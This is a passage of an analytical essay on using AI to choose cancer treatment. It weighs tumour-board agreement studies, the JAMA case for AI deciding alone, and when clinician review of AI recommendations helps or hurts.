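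Many of MedGemma's errors were recommendations of chemotherapy for patients for whom the board had recommended surveillance. At its least random setting, it made this error for 49 of the 84 such patients, while Gemini did so for eight. The guideline text may explain much of that difference, but the study can't show how much because the two models also differ in other ways. Nobody asked outside experts how many of the board's own decisions were harmful.

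### When the board may be wrong

Agreement with a tumor board measures an AI system's accuracy only to the extent that the board is right. Suppose a board picks the best treatment in 80 of 100 cases. A perfect system would agree with it in only those 80. A system that agreed in 95 would repeat at least 15 of the board's 20 mistakes.

Nobody knows how often tumour boards pick the best treatment, but they sometimes depart from guidelines. *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* (Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues, 2026) compared the recommendations of a German board and GPT-5.4 Thinking with the national guidelines in 30 cases after surgery. The board and the model each followed the guidelines fully in 21 cases. Both did so in 17 cases, only the board in four, only the model in four, and neither in five.

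A departure from the guideline isn't necessarily a mistake. For instance, the board may have known that a patient was too frail for the standard drugs, even though the case summary didn't mention it. The reference answers were also one surgical oncologist's reading of the guidelines. So a figure of 21 out of 30 doesn't mean that nine patients would have received bad treatment from the board or the model.

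The disagreements follow a pattern. In the study by Jo and colleagues, all four models differed from the board in 17 cases, none of them among the 31 patients whose tumours surgeons could not remove. Disagreement was more likely when the cancer was in the pancreas, when it had returned or was already under treatment, and when the board was unsure. Krollmann and colleagues found that many of the model's departures from the guideline concerned chemotherapy after surgery in cases where the guideline made it optional.

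Critics of AI could conclude that the models fail where judgement matters most, while supporters could reply that these cases have no single right answer, so two good boards would also disagree about them. Jo and colleagues cite earlier research in which several boards reviewed the same pancreatic cancer cases and made notably different recommendations. To tell whether 70% agreement is poor, researchers would need to give the same cases to a second board and measure how often it agreed with the first.

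Models also give different answers to the same question, which is harder to justify. When Jo and colleagues asked the same question again in a new session, GPT-4o's later answers differed from its first in 30% of cases on average, and Gemini 3 Pro's in 13%. A human board might also change its mind if it saw a case again, but a patient's treatment shouldn't depend on which session the doctor opens. The models' explanations may not help the doctor decide which answer to trust, because in the examples Jo and colleagues reviewed, they were fluent whether or not the recommendation was correct.

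Newer models don't clearly agree with boards more often. GPT-5.2 matched the Korean board slightly less often than the older GPT-4o on first answers, though it was more consistent. In the melanoma study, oncologists rated agreement with the board at an average of 3.30 out of 4 for ChatGPT-5 Thinking and 3.26 for ChatGPT-4o. The newer models may be no better at this task, or they may be better but still disagree with boards because of local habits and facts missing from the summaries, which medical knowledge can't supply. Agreement figures can't show which explanation is right. The newest model in these comparisons is GPT-5.4, from March 2026, and AI companies have released newer ones since.

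### A tumour board that saw the AI's advice

*Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (Buhr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes a small study in which doctors on a working tumour board in Mainz, Germany, used AI recommendations. Two small language models, gemma-3-12b and gpt-oss-20b, ran on an ordinary laptop so that patients' data stayed in the hospital. The board discussed each of 17 patients as usual and made a decision before seeing the models' recommendations. It could then change its decision only if a model had raised something the board had overlooked or misjudged.

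In one of 17 cases (6%, 95% confidence interval 0% to 29%), Gemma pointed out an incidental finding on a CT scan that nobody had followed up, and the board added a further examination. This help came from careful reading of the file and did not change the choice of cancer treatment.

The models did much worse at choosing treatment. Gemma proposed the same first-line treatment as the board for six patients, and gpt-oss did so for seven. Board members flagged potentially hazardous information in 27% of their ratings of Gemma's advice and 17% of their ratings of gpt-oss's. In some cases a model overlooked earlier radiotherapy that was plainly in the documents, or mistook a diagnostic tonsil removal for surgery meant to cure the cancer. Some of this advice could have harmed patients if no clinician had reviewed it.

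These results shouldn't count heavily against larger systems, because the researchers chose models that would fit on a laptop and gave them no guideline text to consult. But the order of events matters for any model. The board decided before seeing the models' advice, which protected it from being swayed by bad advice but may also have made it less willing to accept good advice.

### Better plans and better outcomes

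An AI system can improve records and recommendations without improving patients' health. In a trial of AI in Kenyan primary care, published in *Nature Medicine*, documentation improved but the rate of treatment failure did not fall. The patients did not have cancer, so the result is not direct evidence about oncology, but the same thing could easily happen there.

An AI system might remind the violin maker's oncologist to record his DPYD result, cite the guideline and list every option. Her notes would improve, but he would receive the same drugs. Or she might follow the system's advice and add oxaliplatin. The plan would then match the first choice in NICE's guideline, but it is unclear from the trials whether the drug helps people over 70, and side effects might force him to stop early. In either case, a rater could reasonably give the new plan a higher score even though he might live no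 longer.

Studies of past cases can't show how good AI systems are at choosing cancer treatment, because each patient received only one treatment. Palzer and colleagues followed up four patients with bile duct cancer who had surgery on the board's advice, although ChatGPT had been more reluctant to recommend it. Surgeons removed the whole tumour in two patients, who were both still alive at follow-up. In the other two, surgeons opened the abdomen but could not remove the cancer, and both have since died. The board's advice looks right for the first two, and ChatGPT's caution might have spared the others an operation, but nobody can know how any of the four would have fared on the other plan. Palzer and colleagues also mention a study of hepatocellular carcinoma by Yang and colleagues, in which agreement between language models and doctors did not necessarily mean better outcomes.

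A randomised trial could measure survival, side effects and quality of life directly, but it might have to be very large. Suppose an AI system changes the treatment of one patient in ten, always for the better, and each change raises the chance of being alive and disease-free after five years by 7.5 percentage points, the gain from oxaliplatin for stage III patients in MOSAIC. The average gain across all patients would be only 0.75 points. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need roughly 65,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

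A smaller trial would randomise only patients on whose treatment the AI and the oncologists disagree. Half would get the AI's choice and half the oncologists'. The expected difference would then be the full 7.5 points, and about 650 patients in each group would be enough. Researchers would have to screen some 13,000 cases to find them, but most of those patients would receive the agreed treatment.

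Such a trial would be ethical only if both treatments were reasonable for each patient in it. They are for the violin maker, since competent oncologists already disagree about giving oxaliplatin to patients his age. He might still refuse to take part, because random assignment would determine whether he risked losing feeling in his fingers.

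## What is the case for letting AI decide alone?

The *JAMA* opinion piece that contradicted the AMA's framework, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, makes the case for letting AI decide alone. Ezekiel Emanuel, an oncologist and bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler, a research fellow there, the investor Vinod Khosla, and Khosla's son Neal, who runs an AI health company. They expect AI working by itself to give better care than doctors can give, with or without its help. Applied to treatment, the argument runs:

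1. AI alone does better than physicians, or soon will, at five cognitive tasks: getting relevant information from patients, working out the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases.
2. Where AI alone does consistently better than physicians alone, adding a physician makes the results worse.
3. Physicians owe their patients the best care available.

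So physicians should step back from those tasks once AI is better at them.

Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that the evidence cited for the second premise is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with a better-performing AI got worse results than the AI alone. If the premise holds for cancer treatment, a hospital that requires an oncologist's approval is accepting worse results for its patients to keep a doctor involved.

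Much of the moral case for letting AI decide alone rests on the harm that doctors already do. Emanuel and Baker-Butler, in a reply to critics published on the physician Robert Wachter's blog, cite estimates that US doctors make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. They add that 15% to 35% of older people living at home take drugs that geriatric guidelines advise against. Emanuel has written in *The Atlantic* that ignoring the evidence for AI "could hold untold numbers of Americans back from better health", a line quoted in TheBlaze's *AI doesn’t know you, but a good physician does* (2026). He told Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, that people tend to forgive a death caused by a doctor more readily than one caused by a machine. But if AI would cause fewer deaths, waiting for it to be perfect means more people die, even though nobody can name those who would have lived.

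### The authors' caveats and financial interests

The authors predict that superior autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030, but they don't claim it is ready to take over today. They concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations, that a few recent studies found physicians as good as AI or better, and that language models still behave unpredictably when testers try to trip them up. They would leave surgery and other physical procedures to people. They also make an exception for radiology because AI alone has not reliably beaten radiologists, as epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes.

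Three of the four authors have financial interests in health care or AI. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, which provides primary care online, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI*, a hostile article, reports that Emanuel is a venture partner at an investment firm with a healthcare portfolio. It also complains that *JAMA*'s press release called the opinion piece a "peer-reviewed study". Curai still employs a medical team for prescriptions and complicated cases, according to TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina*, though the law may require it to. The same article says that Emanuel dismissed Vinod Khosla's predictions about AI as nonsense for years and changed his mind only about a year ago.

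These interests are a good reason to check which studies the authors counted, though they don't make the argument wrong. The authors dismissed a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. But epocrates points out that much of the authors' own evidence also comes from models that AI companies have since replaced.

Counting older models' successes while discounting their failures is less of a double standard than it looks. If an old model beat doctors, its successors probably would too, but an old model's failure is weak evidence about newer ones. This reasoning holds only if newer models are better at the task in question. That isn't clear for choosing cancer treatment, since GPT-5.2 agreed with the Korean tumour board slightly less often than the older GPT-4o did.

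### Has AI already beaten physicians?

One of the main pieces of evidence for letting AI decide alone comes from Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), an AI system that interviews patients. Expert physicians compared AMIE with primary care physicians in 159 simulated consultations with actors playing the patients. They rated AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaints in 97% of cases, against 50% for the primary care physicians, and for taking a medication history in 68%, against 45%. AMIE prescribed appropriate treatment in 90% of cases, against 37% for the primary care physicians, according to epocrates.

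The last figure is suspiciously low. If licensed doctors chose appropriate treatment barely a third of the time in ordinary practice, patients would be in serious trouble. It seems more likely that the simulation put the physicians at a disadvantage or that the raters applied a strict standard. Another study in the essay has a similar weakness. In 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, which few doctors do in practice.

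AMIE's thorough interviewing is harder to dismiss, because a rushed doctor may skip the family history and software doesn't have to hurry to the next patient. But the patients were played by actors following scripts, so someone had already decided which facts they knew and could reveal.

Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, objects that many of the studies are simulations, that they were not blinded, and that some don't support the essay's thesis, TecnoAndroid reports. The cardiologist Eric Topol also said that AI's superiority "remains unproven", because the studies were not of real-world medicine. Emanuel replied to Whyte that ChatGPT is less than four years old and the essay looks four years ahead. That is a reasonable defence of a forecast, but it means giving up the first premise as a claim about the present. The prospect of better AI in 2030 is a reason to prepare, but it doesn't justify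 having the violin maker's oncologist step back now.

Emanuel also blames the shortage of real-world studies partly on the lack of rules about regulation, liability and payment. This argument has some merit, since hospitals won't let AI act alone without evidence, and researchers can't easily gather that evidence until hospitals let it. However, researchers can compare an AI system's proposed treatment with a doctor's in real cases without carrying out the AI's proposal.

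Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center did roughly this with o1, a 2024 model from OpenAI. They gave it real, unedited records from an emergency department, and two physicians judged that it outperformed two other, experienced physicians. TechTarget's *AI outperforms docs on clinical reasoning, but not ready for solo work* reports that the researchers warned against concluding that AI was ready to practise alone. Their study partly answers Whyte, because the patients were real. But the model received only text, written by hospital staff who had already examined the patients and decided what to record.

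### The 461 urgent-care visits

A study by Zeltzer and colleagues in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* goes further, because the AI itself gathered information from patients. According to Shahriar in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, a K Health tool asked each patient about 25 questions by chat and read their medical record before an online urgent-care visit. If its confidence was high enough, the tool recommended a diagnosis and treatment. A physician then saw the patient online and made the decisions.

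Experienced physicians later rated the AI's recommendations optimal in 77.1% of the 461 visits and the original physicians' in 67.1%, according to Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026). When the two disagreed and at least one recommendation was inadequate or potentially harmful, the physician's was worse in 71 cases and the AI's in 40.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler stress that the physicians had access to the AI's recommendations and still did worse. If the physicians read the advice and rejected it, the study supports the second premise as well as the first. But if they never opened the advice, they were in effect working alone, and the study provides no evidence about doctors and AI working together.

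Shahriar criticizes the study because most of the patients had simple respiratory or urinary complaints, the raters knew which recommendations came from the AI, and eight of the study's authors worked for K Health. The first two raters also disagreed so strongly in 114 of the 199 visits where the AI and the physician differed that a third had to join them. If experts disagree this often about how to treat common complaints, a ten-point lead depends heavily on who does the rating.

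The researchers also left out 133 visits, about a fifth of those with complete records, in which the AI's confidence was too low for it to recommend anything. Under the harshest assumption, that all of these visits count as misses for the AI, its rate of optimal recommendations would fall from 77% to about 60%. If the physicians did as well in those visits as in the others, their rate would stay at 67%, higher than the AI's.

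That assumption is unfair to the AI in one way, since a good system should pass hard cases to a doctor. But such a system still needs doctors to take those cases, so the study supports dividing patients between AI and physicians more than it supports AI working alone. Zeltzer and colleagues concluded only that a well-designed AI tool could improve clinical decisions about common acute complaints.

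### Who supplies the facts?

Wachter, a critic of the essay who has written a book on AI in medicine, accepts part of its argument. In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026), Emanuel and Baker-Butler quote him as agreeing that AI will often outperform humans "given a curated set of facts", and that doctors may sometimes get in its way. He objects that somebody has to curate the facts, because patients usually don't know which parts of their story are important. Schwamm, a physician, similarly says in The Star's *AI is making doctors answer a question* (2026) that AI can only work with the data it receives about a patient.

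Wachter's evidence is an Oxford study by Bean and colleagues (2026), in which lay people described medical cases to chatbots. The chatbots did substantially worse at diagnosis than when researchers gave them the written cases directly. Whyte also cites research finding that most patients struggle to get the medical advice they need from a chatbot.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that Bean and colleagues tested the wrong thing, because the participants were relaying someone else's symptoms. A participant who read that the patient had the worst headache of their life might tell the chatbot about a "bad headache", while a patient with that headache would say it was the worst of their life. Emanuel and Baker-Butler also argue that AMIE and the K Health tool show that AI can ask the follow-up questions itself.

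The reply is partly right. An ordinary chatbot mostly waits for the user to describe the problem, whereas AMIE leads the interview, so a poor result for one needn't apply to the other. But patients who speak for themselves may still leave out what matters. Chida (2026), in *The Most Important Thing AI Can’t Do in Medicine*, recalls a woman with abdominal pain who had answered all the routine questions. She mentioned that her sister had just been diagnosed with advanced colon cancer only after her doctor noticed her looking at the floor and asked what she was thinking. A question about family history might have revealed this too, and AMIE asked those better than physicians did, though raters were favourable in only half of its cases.

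A violin maker's trade is crucial to deciding whether he should receive oxaliplatin, which can damage the nerves in his hands. He may not mention his work because he doesn't know about this side effect. An oncologist can forget to ask, but a developer can program an AI system to ask every patient who might receive the drug. AI could be more reliable than a person here, provided somebody has foreseen that the question matters.

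Wachter expects AI to eventually learn to turn a messy real case into an accurate summary of the problem, so his objection is mainly about how soon AI will be ready. His more lasting objection is that doctors, like the doormen of expensive apartment buildings, do more than their job title describes.

### Do the results carry over to cancer?

Very little of the evidence so far concerns choosing between cancer treatments. Breast cancer has been listed among the chronic diseases that AI can manage, along with diabetes, osteoarthritis and high blood fats. A randomised trial from 2023 produced a strong result for diabetes. Patients who used a voice-based AI system to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

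Insulin dosing suits this kind of automation because it has a target number. The patient measures his blood sugar, the system changes the dose, and within days the next readings show whether the change worked. A surgeon has already removed the violin maker's tumour, so there is nothing left to measure that would show whether his chemotherapy is working. If the cancer comes back in three years, it might have come back on the other regimen too. Neither an AI system nor an oncologist can use his results to correct the choice in time to help him. The closest match to insulin dosing in cancer care is adjusting doses to blood counts and side effects.

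On the fourth task, the paper claims only that AI is good at prescribing treatment that follows guidelines. For an older person with an infection, that may be enough to choose the treatment. But guidelines allow the violin maker either regimen, so a system could follow them every time and still not help him choose.

Prasad, an oncologist, gives examples in *The war between OpenAI, Gemini, ChatGPT, for the most accurate responses* of questions that doctors supposedly put to AI about real cancer patients. One asks whether to give a fourth cycle of chemotherapy to a patient with bile duct cancer whose oxaliplatin dose was already down by a quarter and whose platelet count was falling. Prasad first wants to know what treatment the patient had before and whether the tumour has mutations that would point to other drugs. Without those details, an accurate answer to the question can miss the best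 treatment. Another question concerns chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and Prasad expects that the leading specialists would disagree on the answer. Such disagreement makes it hard to establish that AI is "better than physicians" in oncology.

Prasad nevertheless thinks it "absolutely possible" that AI will make some medical decisions better than most doctors, and better than doctors using AI. In a separate comment on the essay, Prasad was surprised that anyone would disagree. The oncology evidence supports little more than that possibility. The second premise applies only where AI is consistently better, but GatorOnco's plans tied with the oncologists' on correctness and safety.

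Ranji adds in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"* that decades of efforts to improve hospitals have shown that doing better on measurable steps doesn't always make patients healthier, and that the Kenyan trial fits this lesson.

### Does a duty to give the best care settle who decides?

Suppose better evidence shows that the first two premises are true for chemotherapy after bowel surgery. The oncologist's duty to give the best care would then require her to give the violin maker the treatment the AI recommends, but she wouldn't yet have to give up the decision, because she could read the recommendation and prescribe the treatment herself.

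Defenders of the argument would answer with the second premise. If an oncologist keeps the power to override the AI, she will sometimes use it, and her patients will do worse on average. A doctor who knows that she makes dosing mistakes at the end of a night shift may have a duty to let the pharmacist calculate the doses. By the same reasoning, an oncologist who knows that her overrides do more harm than good may have a duty to stop making them.

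This argument is serious, but it's about averages. Imagine 100 patients, for whom the AI would choose the best treatment 90 times and the oncologist 80 times. If the AI decides alone, sixteen patients might get better treatment than she would have given them, and six might get worse. This isn't unfair to the six if nobody could have identified them beforehand, because each of the 100 then had good reason to prefer the AI. But sometimes there are signs that a patient may be one of the six, such as an unusual job, a rare combination of illnesses, or obvious gaps in their record. If the oncologist can recognise most of the six in advance, patients do best when she decides for those and the AI decides for the rest, so the duty to give the best care requires her to stay involved.

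The argument also depends on everyone agreeing about what "best" means. Emanuel and Baker-Butler compare doctors who supervise AI with people who drive cars that have automatic safety features. They say such cars still kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would. The comparison works for errors that everyone wants to avoid, such as an overdose. But the passenger in a driverless car still chooses where to go, and the violin maker is making that kind of choice when he weighs a relapse against numb fingers.

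He may not need an oncologist to help him choose. An AI system could ask about his work, explain the trial results for people over 70 and leave the choice to him. Lantos, who found chatbots better than his own doctors at understanding what was wrong with him, predicts that AI will counsel patients and present their options while doctors "insert the stents". This may be the most attractive form of AI-only care for a patient who can decide for himself.

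Being the better judge doesn't usually give anyone the right to decide for another adult. The violin maker can refuse chemotherapy that every expert recommends, and his hospital has no right to move him to a more accurate oncologist against his will. It would likewise need his agreement before handing his case to an AI system. Some patients would probably refuse, since a large minority in the UK survey by Colliver and colleagues had doubts even about AI assistance.

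The same respect for choice means that if AI really were better and the violin maker wanted to rely on it, his oncologist's wish to stay involved would be a poor reason to stop him. Regulators could still insist on good evidence first, as they do with drugs that some patients would gladly take untested. So a duty to give the best care is a much stronger reason to offer AI-only decisions, once they have proved better, than to impose them.

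### When there is no oncologist

Another argument for letting AI decide alone is that many people live where there is no oncologist. For them, the alternative to AI may be no specialist care at all, so the argument doesn't require AI to be better than an oncologist.

If the violin maker lived in such a place, getting either of two reasonable regimens would matter more than choosing between them, since the case for some chemotherapy is much stronger than the case for adding oxaliplatin. A system that sometimes picked the second-best regimen could still do him a lot of good.

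It could also do harm that nobody would catch. MedGemma, the smaller model in the Turkish study, often recommended chemotherapy for patients whom the tumour board wanted only to monitor. A clinic with little money or a poor internet connection might have to run a small model like this. The claim that AI is better than nothing therefore needs testing in the places where people would rely on it. In *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a Hindustan Times column, the Indian physician Rajiva Gupta makes the related point that systems validated elsewhere may not fit India.

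An AI system's choice also isn't enough to treat anyone. Someone has to examine the specimen, supply the drugs, check the blood counts and look after a patient who becomes dangerously ill. Where those people are missing, the right recommendation may itself be different, since oxaliplatin needs staff who can give a drip safely and capecitabine tablets don't. And where those people exist, AI can advise them, as OpenEvidence does for the rural doctor in Gallagher's report. Some tools for remote areas stop even earlier. Vox Cura, a chat application for places without doctors, suggests likely diagnoses but can't prescribe, according to Dartmouth Health's *How Will Doctors Use AI in the Future?*

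Supporters of AI-only care could reply that a local doctor who knows little about colon cancer is the person least able to correct an AI system's mistakes. That may be true for the choice of drugs, but the doctor could still notice that the patient is too frail for chemotherapy or that the system has another patient's test results.

The main moral objection to AI-only care is that it would become a lower class of medicine. Wachter predicts in his book that doctors using AI will provide the best care, while AI-only care will be medicine's "economy class". Gupta wants AI to extend primary care where specialists are scarce, but he says India must avoid AI-only care for people who can't afford a doctor.

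The *JAMA* essay rejects Wachter's ranking and predicts that AI alone will give the best care. If that is correct, wealthy patients who insist on a doctor will pay more for worse decisions, whereas if Wachter is right, poor patients will get the worse decisions. Care is unequal either way, but forbidding AI-only care wouldn't change that, because a patient with no oncologist would still have none and would lose the AI system too. It would be hard to justify this to that patient on the grounds that richer people have something better.

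The objection is stronger when it concerns the future. Governments and hospitals decide how many oncologists to train and employ, so scarcity is partly their own doing. If AI-only care is legal wherever no oncologist is available, a hospital can save money by not replacing an oncologist who retires, then claim that its patients have no alternative. An exception for scarcity would need a test that a hospital can't meet by cutting staff, such as proof that it has tried to recruit an oncologist and can't get one to review cases remotely. The exception should also end when an oncologist becomes available.

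## Does a clinician's review make the decisions better or worse?

A clinician who reviews an AI system's recommendations will correct some of its mistakes, but she will also sometimes replace a good recommendation with a worse one. Let e be the share of the AI's recommendations that are wrong, d the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of sound recommendations that she replaces with worse ones. Her review reduces errors only if:

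e × d > (1 − e) × f

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors (d = 50%) and changes one in twenty of its correct recommendations to wrong ones (f = 5%). If the AI is wrong in 10% of 1,000 cases, she corrects 50 of its 100 errors and introduces 45 new ones, so her review prevents a net five errors. If a better AI is wrong in only 5% of cases, she corrects 25 errors and introduces about 48. About 73 patients then get the wrong treatment, compared with 50 without her review, even though she is as skilled and careful as before.

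If a reviewer corrects a share d of the AI's errors and spoils a share f of its sound recommendations, she breaks even when the AI's error rate is f ÷ (d + f), or about 9% in this example. A reviewer who corrected 80% of errors and spoiled only 1% of sound recommendations would still be useful with an AI that erred in 2% of cases. With a good AI, f matters more than d because the AI makes many more sound recommendations than errors.

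### When the errors caught are the deadly ones

The formula counts all errors equally, but some errors in cancer treatment kill patients and others make little difference. If H is the average harm from an error that the reviewer corrects, and h the average harm from one that she adds, review reduces harm when e × d × H > (1 − e) × f × h. With the better AI, she corrects 25 errors and adds about 48, so the errors she corrects must be about twice as harmful on average as the ones she adds for review to reduce harm.

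That could easily be true. If three of the 25 errors she corrected were full doses of capecitabine for patients whose DPYD variants would have made the drug lethal, and all 48 new errors were leaving out oxaliplatin for someone who should have had it, she would have increased the number of errors but saved three lives.

But milder errors add up. If oxaliplatin would have helped those 48 patients as much as it helped stage III patients in MOSAIC, three or four more of them will relapse or die within five years because she left it out. People would remember the three lethal doses she stopped but couldn't tell which relapses her decisions caused, so a hospital that judges review by the disasters it prevents will probably overrate it.

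Reviewers may also be better or worse at spotting deadly errors than at spotting errors in general, but this is hard to measure because deadly errors are rare. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) point out in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* that if serious harm occurs in about 1% of cases, a hospital needs around 1,000 cases with an agreed right answer to expect ten examples. If reviewers caught five of the ten, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 80%.

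### Who is better, the clinician or the AI?

The most cited evidence on human review comes largely from outside cancer care. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

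When people performed better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI performed better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own. The *JAMA* essay relies on the second finding.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. In one set of experiments, people sorted photographs of birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people managed 55% and the AI 73%, but together they reached only 69%, presumably because people who were bad at the task also couldn't tell well when the AI was wrong.

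Those experiments mostly tested older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 newer papers. People with AI again did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. The 0.35 figure comes from only 54 experiments. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, with small checks by the researchers, so some of the data may be wrong.

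*AutoAnalysis* is less encouraging for experts than the 2024 review. AI helped people a great deal only when it was better at the task than they were. An oncologist who outperforms her AI system therefore can't assume that consulting it will improve her decisions.

The results for medicine are similar but weaker. The *JAMA* essay also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, and Medical Economics quotes the review as finding that physicians with AI did no better than AI alone. A hospital might still accept a reviewer who makes no difference on average if she catches the deadly errors. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises the same review more favourably, reporting that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, though clinicians with AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

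*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant comparison is between physicians with AI and physicians without it. That is the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to give its oncologists an AI adviser, and physicians usually do better with one. But the comparison can't show whether physicians' review makes the AI's recommendations better or worse.

### Seven studies that counted both

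*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives the counts used to calculate the figures for d and f below, for seven studies of medical diagnosis. In each study, clinicians gave their own answer, saw the AI's, then made a final decision.

| Task | Accuracy alone: clinicians / AI | AI's errors corrected (d) | AI's sound answers lost (f) | Errors corrected / added per 1,000 cases |
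|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee injuries on MRI | 76% / 80% | 66% | 20% | 131 / 161 |
| Heart rhythms on ECG | 59% / 70% | 29% | 17% | 86 / 121 |
| Bleeding risk on colonoscopy video | 73% / 83% | 49% | 16% | 80 / 136 |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% / 81% | 39% | 10% | 76 / 80 |
| Spinal fractures on X-ray | 79% / 78% | 86% | 11% | 191 / 87 |
| Activity of ulcerative colitis | 83% / 80% | 63% | 10% | 126 / 83 |
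| Growths in the bowel | 77% / 73% | 42% | 5% | 113 / 40 |

In the first four studies, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the clinicians' final decisions were worse than the AI's own. In the other three, the clinicians were more accurate than the AI and improved on its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in 2024.

However, only the studies of spinal fractures and bowel growths used a real AI, and review helped in both. The other five, including all four in which review made decisions worse, used a simulated one. The tasks also had a known right answer and usually only two possible answers, which makes an error much easier to recognise than in a choice between chemotherapy regimens.

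Campagner and colleagues also consider the case where the AI is more accurate than the clinician and the final decision is always one of their two answers. They prove that the team can then be more accurate than the AI alone only if clinicians who overrule it are right more often than wrong. In the knee study, clinicians kept their own answer over the AI's 440 times and were right only 202 times.

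### Why reviewers miss the AI's errors

Automation bias lowers d, because the reviewer accepts errors that she could have caught. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. More experienced radiologists were also misled, but less so.

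When the AI is wrong about a mammogram, reviewers are right only if they correct its error, so their accuracy on those mammograms equals d, the share of the AI's errors they correct. Suppose an AI is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and d is 20%. A reviewer would correct 20 of those errors, so her review would reduce the total number of errors only if she changed fewer than 20 of the AI's 900 correct recommendations to wrong ones.

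Training doesn't seem to remove the bias. In a randomised trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, physicians who received incorrect recommendations from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in how to use AI.

But the size of the bias varies a lot. In the bowel study, endoscopists who had first given the right answer switched to the AI's wrong one in 540 of 1,494 cases, or 36%. In the knee study, radiologists did so in 21 of 223 cases, or 9%. The endoscopists' review still improved on the AI's answers, because they rarely rejected the correct ones.

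A reviewer with no automation bias will still miss errors that she would have made herself. Amoei and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical audit of 1,000 cases. Only the AI is wrong in 60 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, and both are wrong in 15. If the clinician always keeps to her own judgement, she corrects 60 of the AI's 75 errors, so d is 80%. But she also adds 80 errors, which leaves 95 in total, 20 more than the AI would have made without her.

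She could still help by choosing when to overrule the AI. If she kept her own decision in 45 of the 60 cases where only the AI was wrong, and accepted the AI's in half of the 80 where only she was wrong, she would correct 45 of the AI's errors and add 40 of her own. The final decisions would contain 70 errors, compared with 75 for the AI alone and 95 for her alone. So a clinician who is less accurate than the AI can improve its decisions, provided she has some sense of when she is likely to be right.

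Neither of them catches the 15 shared errors, and a hospital can't assume that such errors will be rare. A language model doesn't get tired at the end of a clinic, which is a reason to expect it to fail on different patients than a doctor does. But it was trained on text written by doctors, and some cases are hard for everyone. In breast screening, lesions that radiologists find difficult to diagnose also tend to be difficult for AI. Cancer treatment may be similar, because the Korean tumour board disagreed with the language models more often when it was unsure itself.

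### Why reviewers reject good advice

Clinicians can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, which raises f. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is known to be more accurate, appeared in roughly 75% of studies of it, according to Medical Economics' account of the *JAMA* essay. It was strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians, which is a concern for cancer care, where specialists review treatment.

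The bad result in the knee study came mostly from radiologists keeping their own wrong answers. They did so in 238 of the 284 cases where they had answered wrongly and the AI was right. Campagner and colleagues explain the four bad results as a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI leads people to stop correcting it. The knee study doesn't fit that explanation very well, because its radiologists corrected two-thirds of the AI's errors, a higher share than the endoscopists in the bowel study did.

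They may have resisted the AI for reasons other than an aversion to algorithms. People tend to defend an answer they have just committed to, and they might have resisted a colleague too. They may also have had no good reason to think the AI was more accurate. LaRocco and colleagues found low support for AI prescribing among US prescribers, but this isn't evidence of algorithm aversion either, because nobody had shown those prescribers an AI that prescribed better than they did.

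Automation bias and algorithm aversion are difficult to fix together. If a hospital warns its oncologists to be more sceptical of an AI that errs in 5% of cases, they may correct 70% of its errors instead of 50%, which prevents ten more errors per 1,000 cases. But if they also spoil 7% of its sound recommendations instead of 5%, that adds 19 errors. The warning then leads to nine more wrong treatment decisions per 1,000 cases, even though the oncologists may well feel they are being more careful.

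### Losing the skill to review

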